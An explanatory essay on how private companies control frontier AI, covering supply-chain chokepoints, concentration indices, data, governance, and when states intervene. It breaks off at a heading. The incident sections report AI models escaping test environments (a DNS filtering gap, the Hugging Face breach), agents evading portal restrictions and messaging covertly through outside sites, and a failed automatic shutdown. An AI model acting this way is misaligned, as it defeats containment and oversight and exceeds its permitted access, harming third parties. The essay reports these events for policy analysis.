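# Private control of frontier AI and when states should step in

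## What the leading AI companies control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build almost all of them. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and a few others. Within the law, these companies decide what to train, how long to test it, whom to sell it to and when to withdraw it. A bad decision can harm people who never dealt with the company that made it. Governments, scholars and the companies disagree about how much of this authority private companies should have and when a state should take over some of it.

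Much of that disagreement depends on what the companies hold. Building a model takes compute, which means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform. It also takes data, meaning the text, images and other material the model learns from. Training runs the data through the chips and adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. The weights are the finished product, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Most of the leading American developers therefore keep theirs secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, at present mostly Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and the developer can never take back.

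### From chip to customer

Suppose Anthropic trains a new version of its model Claude at a data center campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the campus and Anthropic uses it, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

The AI supply chain starts with chips, well before the training run. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, as Akimitsu reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either company could refuse an order, and a government with authority over it could forbid the sale. Blocking a sale would take effect slowly, because it would stop new data centres from being equipped but leave chips already installed running.

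Amazon comes next, because it designs the Trainium chips on the campus and is the cloud provider, renting out the data-centre capacity. If Amazon refused to run the machines, training there would stop immediately. The contracts that set out when Amazon may refuse are mostly private. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic also rents from Google, the cloud company CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, so Amazon could severely slow the model's development but probably could not end it.

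Anthropic has more options than anyone else in the chain. It can abandon the training run, keep the finished model in house, offer it to a few customers or forbid particular uses. It can also switch the model off later, because customers can reach the weights only through Anthropic's own service or a partner's. Its control over a partner's service is less complete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control over the compute a cloud company uses to sell the developer's model. The customer at the end of the chain can stop only its own use.

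A state can step in at any of these points. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the episode as proof that a government can revoke access to frontier AI within days. China has intervened at the opposite end of the supply chain. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and the next year it banned gallium exports to the United States.

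Open weights remove most of these stopping points. Once users have downloaded a model, they can run it without the developer's servers, and compute is the only thing that others can still withhold.

### Who owns the compute

Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak computing speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million of them, a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI calculates that these five American "hyperscalers" together held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not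 counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

Governments and universities once owned a much larger share of the world's AI supercomputers. Companies held 40 percent of total performance in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The performance of the leading industry systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that high fixed costs favour firms that can finance large projects themselves.

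The companies that own the most compute are often not the ones that train frontier models on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025: OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), so outsiders cannot say with confidence which laboratory used the most. Together, the five laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller models and other companies' work.

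Money is harder to count, because the published totals measure different things. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, more than eight times the 2022 level, according to Stanford figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). That total leaves out most of what large companies spend on their own chips and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's output. It also estimates that a single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, will cost about $58 billion at its full planned size. Very few companies can pay for such projects out of profits, and the hyperscalers now put most of their operating profits into them.

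### Measuring concentration

Economists and antitrust agencies usually summarise a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are in percent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

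By the estimates above, Google owns 25 percent of AI compute, Microsoft 17.5, Amazon 12.5, Meta 11.25 and Oracle 5. The squares of these shares add up to 625 + 306 + 156 + 127 + 25 = 1,239. The other 29 percent belongs to owners of unknown size, who would add almost nothing if they are all tiny and about 140 if each is as large as Oracle. The index is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, which is equivalent to seven or eight equal firms and below the agencies' threshold.

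If the five leading laboratories are treated as the whole market, the same calculation on the compute they use gives about 2,220, well above the threshold. Both figures describe the same industry at the same date, but they differ because an index for "AI" depends on who is counted.

Akimitsu applies the index to each layer of the supply chain separately, using data as of July 2026. The table runs upstream, from the customer to the raw materials.

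| Market | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

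Concentration rises steeply further up the supply chain, and Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part. The upstream figures are solid enough; ASML, for example, clearly has no competitor. The chip figure is less clear. Analysts estimate that a single firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies 86 percent of AI accelerators, but this probably covers only chips sold to other companies, because Google's own TPUs make up almost 4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's customers are also concentrated, with the four or five largest bringing in about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes from the company's disclosures.

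The main threat from an upstream monopoly is that it can cut off supply. Raising the price of an input increases a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.1 percent, but a chipmaker who could not get gallium would be unable to make the chip.

The low score for models is much less reliable. It is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many different models. This traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI serves around a billion people. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, a share that is unlikely to reflect AI use as a whole. Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy and also cites an index of about 490 for the organisations that release frontier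 models. That index counted 164 models in 2025 alone, a much broader group than the handful at the top, and a broader group lowers the index. Grouping the same developers by country gives a much higher index, about 5,539 for 2026 on provisional data, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

A different method gives some support to the ordering of the layers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Counting ties instead of sales, and converting to the same scale, they get an index of 540 for compute and hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. Hardware still ranks above models, but the levels are hard to compare with Akimitsu's because a tie worth billions counts the same as a small one. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting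 by revenue would raise the levels. The most connected tenth of companies hold 80 percent of the ties, and that share has risen slowly since late 2023 even as more companies joined the network. However, the effective number of equal-sized firms also rose, which suggests that concentration fell.

All of these figures concern market power, the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals, and have little to do with danger. A developer with 3 percent of a market adds only 3² = 9 points to the index, a negligible amount, but can still release a model that helps strangers break into computer networks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, tried it on a simulated attack against a company network. Woodward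 and Rogoyski report that it completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the best closed models, with their outer safeguards off, did so six or seven times. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that models under test with reduced safeguards had left an environment the company believed to be isolated and reached the live systems of another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI's market share played no part in that. If ten more companies of equal skill entered the market, the index would fall, but ten more companies could make the same mistake.

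### Data

Data fits the index poorly because the data that matters comes from sources with very different owners. Public text, such as web pages, books and computer code, is in practice open to anyone with the means to collect and process it. It gives no company a lasting advantage over the others, though the right to use it is in dispute. A court in Munich held OpenAI directly liable for copyright infringement in training its GPT-4 models, and music publishers are suing Anthropic, alleging that it illegally downloaded more than 20,000 songs.

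Access to licensed content depends on the ability to pay. Cen and colleagues describe the case of Reddit, a discussion site whose users have written an enormous archive of questions and answers. In May 2024, OpenAI struck a deal with Reddit worth around $70 million, according to press estimates. Reddit then changed its policy to require a licence for any commercial use of its data. Its agreements with OpenAI and Google run out in 2027, and by July 2026 Reddit was reconsidering what it gained from such deals, since Google's AI summaries were reducing traffic to websites. A company that spends tens of billions on compute can easily afford $70 million, but that may be the whole budget of a university or a new firm.

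AI companies also buy all or part of businesses that hold or prepare data. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which was then helping Meta's rival Google prepare training data. Three months earlier xAI had acquired the social network X, gaining access to its posts and users.

Usage records are the most exclusive kind of data. The questions people ask a chatbot, the answers they reject and the corrections they type can show a developer where a model fails. Only the company that runs the service collects these records, and nobody can scrape them from the web. A company with more users collects more of them, and the resulting improvements can attract still more users. The size of this advantage is unclear. In the map that Cen and colleagues drew, ties are spread more evenly in data than in any other layer they measured. But the map records only dealings between organisations,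 so it leaves out the usage logs that each company keeps to itself.

### Owning and controlling

Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), shows how often one company owns a data centre and another uses it. The power figures also come from this ranking.

| Data centre | Power for computing | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | about 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
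| Colossus 2, Tennessee | about 946 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | about 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Four in five of these power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the three could actually rank differently. Microsoft is building a larger site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW planned for 2028, and OpenAI is among its users.

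OpenAI and Anthropic own their weights but very little of the hardware that runs them. The companies that rent them hardware are also their investors. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it committed up to $25 billion more; in return, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon also develops its own models. Google is likewise both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, but its Gemini models, unlike Amazon's, compete with Claude at the frontier. SpaceXAI, another direct rival, rents Anthropic all of its older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Marciniak sees a conflict of interest in such arrangements because the same company can be a customer's supplier, investor and competitor.

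An investor's power over a developer depends on the terms of the investment. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is nonvoting preferred stock, according to Amazon filings quoted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so Amazon has no vote on whether Anthropic releases a model. Any leverage Amazon has comes from its contract to supply Anthropic with compute. Cutting off that compute would damage the value of Amazon's own investment, which was the primary source of a $12.3 billion gain Amazon recorded in a single quarter. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and sells it cloud services, but it also keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to press reports in the dataset of Cen and colleagues. Microsoft would keep that right even if the two companies fell out.

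Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory don't rent chips from outside companies for most of their work. Each laboratory's parent company owns the chips, pays the researchers and holds the model weights, so a single board can decide everything from the budget to the release date. A developer that rents chips needs at least one willing supplier. This gives suppliers some power to check the developer, but they profit from every hour of use and so have little reason to object on safety grounds. Who makes the final decisions within each developer depends on its corporate structure.

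Governments appear in this network mostly as customers. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers, and chip and data-centre firms ranked highest, while the US military and US federal agencies were among the lowest. But the US government did not need chips, shares or a place in the supply chain to issue the order that took two Claude models off the market in June. Within days, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, described this power as a risk that buyers of Anthropic's stock would have to weigh.

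## The risk decisions companies make alone

The June order was an exception. The company that builds a frontier model makes most of the choices that affect how dangerous the model is to other people, and no official has to approve them. Such a choice is a risk decision, and a company's freedom to make it without permission is its discretion.

Three laws limit that discretion directly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document what their models can do and to reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose information about their frontier models. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that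 neither state law lets a regulator halt a release or requires particular safeguards. The EU requires safeguards, but it sets no standard for how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

| Decision | Who else bears the risk | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Anyone whose computers it can reach during training | No licence; EU duty to reduce systemic risk |
| Test it | The same outsiders, and later users if the tests miss something | EU duty to document capabilities |
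| Release it | Users and strangers | State disclosure rules; EU duty to reduce systemic risk |
| Withhold it | People it would have helped | None |
| Choose who gets it early | Everyone left off the list | No AI-specific rule, though export orders can exclude foreigners |
| Pause work | Customers and investors; if the company carries on, everyone else | No duty to pause; antitrust law may restrict a joint pause |
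| Disclose an incident | People and organisations the model affected | EU duty to report serious incidents to regulators; little in the US |
| Report a user to police | Possible victims, and the user if the report is wrong | No AI-specific duty; negligence claims are before the courts |

Almost no rules govern a company's decision to withhold a model or pause work, probably because lawmakers rarely worry that a company will be too careful. The gaps in the rules on training, testing and disclosure matter more. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

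### Withholding a model and choosing who gets it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers have not yet found or fixed. Anthropic kept the model off general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to helping them secure their systems.

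The reasoning was that a defender who gets the model first can fix a flaw before a criminal with an equally good model can exploit it. That head start lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model, and Anthropic can't control when that happens. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was weaker at attacking networks but headed for open release, arrived three months later.

A programme like this protects people unevenly. If the maker of a common operating system has access, its repairs reach everyone who installs the update. A power company with access can check its own systems, but a hospital outside the programme still runs specialised software that nobody has checked. How much outsiders gained therefore depended on which organisations Anthropic picked. No law specified whom it had to include, and those it left out had no right of appeal. Restricting the model to the chosen group was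 also hard, and within weeks there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models.

Just Security considers Anthropic's choices reasonable but objects that "no government could have stopped the company if it had chosen otherwise." A rival with the same model might have sold it to everybody or published the weights. This case can't show how likely that is, because Anthropic used its discretion carefully. It does show that the state acted late, since by the time of the June order against Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had already decided by itself that a model of the same class was safe enough to sell to the public.

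### A promise to pause

Anthropic tried to limit its own discretion in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability to safeguards, and the company promised to pause if a model reached a level for which it did not have the safeguards ready. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* sets out the argument for the change, which is that a developer that paused alone would fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had hoped in 2023 that the policy would inspire rivals to adopt similar measures. According to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to the market and called the change a pragmatic response to new realities. Anthropic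 raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of around $380 billion.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company another reason to loosen its commitments.

If AI companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic was right that a lone pause would achieve little, and its critics were also right that abandoning the promise made the race worse. Suppose each of two laboratories would most like to race while the other pauses, and would least like to pause while the other races, but both would rather pause together than race together. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would prefer a joint pause. This argument is weaker if a lone pause might persuade others to follow, or if the leading company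 is so far ahead that it could stop for months and keep its lead. Outsiders cannot easily check either condition.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the promise was never worth much. Khlaaf argues that the policy focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current systems, though people had already used Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to write malware and in a theft of Mexican government data. Khlaaf said Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety". This criticism and the Center for AI Safety's lead to different conclusions, because if the old policy was mostly marketing, the public lost little protection in February.

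The policy still exists. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" before its stock-market listing, the company pointed to the policy as the document that sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. But Anthropic wrote the policy, judges whether it has met the conditions and can change them. Customers and employees who relied on the 2023 promise had no say in the 2026 version.

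### A pause on OpenAI's own terms

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports that Anthropic, when asked to compare, saw no need to slow down itself.

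The September pause followed a more specific failure. On September 20 an OpenAI research model was working on a question in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used that gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

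OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It set its own conditions for resuming, which were to validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run to replace it. The public learned of the pause on September 25. On September 28 OpenAI postponed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI resumed training on October 1.

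Also on September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines on what evidence it thought should exist before anyone continued a frontier training run. The guidelines borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI. A nuclear operator also has to convince a regulator, which can refuse permission, whereas OpenAI wrote the guidelines, gathered the evidence and decided three days later that it could continue the run.

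OpenAI later allowed some outside scrutiny. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company announced that it had admitted assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models, to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outsiders with access to the systems can catch mistakes that the company's staff miss. But they are there by invitation, and no law obliges OpenAI to invite them again.

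No government had asked for the pause, though critics can fairly call it short and self-policed. Asked about AI that same week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A longer pause that covered several companies would also face a legal obstacle, because antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

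### Telling the public

OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, caused a series of incidents in 2026. The public heard about some within days and about others only after months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages through a German wiki and other outside sites | Earlier in 2026 | September |
| An agent gets past restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal | June | September |
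| Models break into Hugging Face | July | July |
| Agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | September 25 |
| A research model escapes its training environment | September 20 | September 25 |

The incidents on US government websites were fairly mild. Agents read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and posted some of it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. They also used developer keys they had found online to fetch Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached nonpublic SEC information or changed anything on its sites. Transluce, working independently, reported a more serious incident in which agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried a crude hack on the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and OpenAI has not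 confirmed that the agents were its.

Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI discovered the incidents during a review of unexpected model behaviour that was still under way in September. Neither they nor Condon give the date OpenAI first knew. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), the incidents took place without the company's knowledge, and Altman conceded that it had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing such incidents.

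The missing discovery date matters because it would show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the summer's activity and how much came after. A legal duty to report would have helped if OpenAI knew in July and chose to stay silent, but would have changed little if poor monitoring meant it found the activity only in September. The discovery date is also missing in the Australian case, where an agent got around restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June and the authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

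The Hugging Face breach shows both kinds of delay. OpenAI conceded in its own technical report that, weeks before the breach, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, in a post that did not identify OpenAI as the source. OpenAI came forward the following week. An anonymous source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the company had briefed the Trump administration before its announcement.

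OpenAI explains the uneven record by dividing incidents into two classes. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and other companies, and says it disclosed the breach the day after it investigated. It classed the messages on the German wiki as misalignment, meaning undesired behaviour by a model, and considered them similar to behaviour it had described before. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* also quotes the company admitting that it needed to expand its disclosure practices for misalignment.

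The distinction makes some sense, because a laboratory running millions of tests will see a lot of odd behaviour, and publishing all of it would bury the serious cases. But the company decides where to draw it and has a commercial interest in that decision. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters found that agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned messages, and that OpenAI had kept this quiet for months. They describe the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking, but the people who ran those sites might still have wanted to know about it.

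In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases and began a new process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events" and that voluntary disclosure has limits. Under California's law, for example, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that breaks into a company and copies its passwords might not qualify.

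Outsiders filled part of the gap. Transluce found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and brought them to OpenAI. It also found attempts on other federal and state sites that it could not clearly tie to any company. This kind of detection works only when an agent leaves a public trail.

### Telling the police

Companies also have to decide what to do when a user seems dangerous. OpenAI is facing lawsuits because it did not warn police about a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the user's account in June 2025 over content about violence, and it considered contacting the Canadian police. It has said the activity did not meet its threshold at the time, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

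In Canada and the United States, common law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, except in certain special relationships. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot company is in a similar position. People tell chatbots things they would once have told only a therapist, and OpenAI, like a therapist, may be the only one who hears them. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats.

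Scale is the main argument for a high threshold. Suppose a service has a billion users, one in a million of whom is planning violence, and its screening system catches 99 percent of those planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. (These figures are invented, except the number of users.) The system would flag 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. If the company reported every flag, police would visit about a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one, and some of those visits would end badly. Users who feared a visit might also stop mentioning violent thoughts to anyone.

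This argument applies less well to Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had already flagged the account, judged it bad enough to ban and discussed whether to call the police. By then it had to decide what to do about one user its staff had reason to worry about. A ban protected OpenAI's service but did nothing for people in Tumbler Ridge, who could not have known that anyone had seen a warning sign.

A court can order compensation, which can push other companies to report earlier. But it does so years later, and only if the plaintiffs can show that a warning would have prevented the deaths. Other plaintiffs are now suing AI companies over a different harm, the companies' loss of control of their models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #86*.

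### Checks inside the company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who within the company can block a decision that no official has to approve. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards for a dangerous capability. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. The framework rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and for "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development. Leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

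OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. It states that the Preparedness Framework covers situations in which the company's practices go beyond the law, and that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI remains free to rewrite those extra protections.

The leading developers have also built their missions into their corporate structures, in different ways. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares three developers. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a capped-profit company, and then turned that company into a public benefit corporation, which the law allows to pursue a stated social purpose as well as profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees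 of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect directors to its board.

Lévesque finds that the three structures make little difference. All three companies say they aim to benefit humanity, yet all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of the technology. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needs investors.

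That conclusion is a little too strong given the events of 2026. Keeping Mythos off the market cost Anthropic sales, and OpenAI's pauses left expensive hardware idle. One can reply that a reputation for caution also attracts customers, and that a pause of two weeks or less does much less harm to a company than losing the lead. The February change to Anthropic's policy supports that reply, since it concerned the case in which caution would have meant falling behind. The evidence is consistent with the narrower claim that the structures leave room for caution when a company can absorb the losses, but nobody has yet seen one hold when the losses were too large to absorb.

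Outsiders have few ways to enforce the companies' missions. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. The law doesn't set how much weight each should get, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. To do so, they need 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, of which 2 percent is $30 billion. The listing therefore made it far easier for investors to sue, but not for the other people whose interests the directors must weigh against theirs.

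OpenAI has one more outside check, because state attorneys general supervise charities and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured terms that require the directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. This is probably the most enforceable promise any of the developers has made, because an attorney general could go to court over a breach.

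Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor. A critical post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It objects that at least one director the trust appointed has no visible record of concern about catastrophic risk. That is thin evidence of weakness. A dispute in which the trustees opposed management over a release, and the public could see who won, would be a stronger test.

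The gap between Anthropic's image and its legal obligations became a public dispute on November 18, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement mainly criticises Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It argues that Anthropic warns this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three supporting complaints: the company presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

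More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The number of signatures shows that the distrust is widespread, though most signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. The complaint about the pause commitments is the easiest to verify, because Anthropic changed a published policy. The central charge, that Anthropic is racing to build something it considers dangerous, is a dispute about strategy. Anthropic's defenders can accept the charge and still argue that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one.

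Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in the run-up to the listing. A spokesperson told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. Even if the claim about safeguards is true, it compares Anthropic only with its rivals, and the whole industry could be taking too much risk.

The statement asks readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but does not name anyone who should make the company's decisions instead. The signatories would struggle to agree on who that should be. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

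## The case for leaving decisions with companies

Some argue that AI developers should keep making their own risk decisions, and that courts and ordinary law should deal with the harm when they decide badly. Supporters of this view differ over how much new law they would accept. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that broad taxes and generally applicable regulations are enough. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would accept a federal AI law if it overrode state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". After the November elections, he predicted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that only a light-touch law could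 survive President Trump's veto.

Among the developers, Meta comes closest to this position, in an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "The Future Is for Everyone". *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the essay with policy statements from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only Meta rejected the whole idea of reviewing models before release.

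### Why companies should decide

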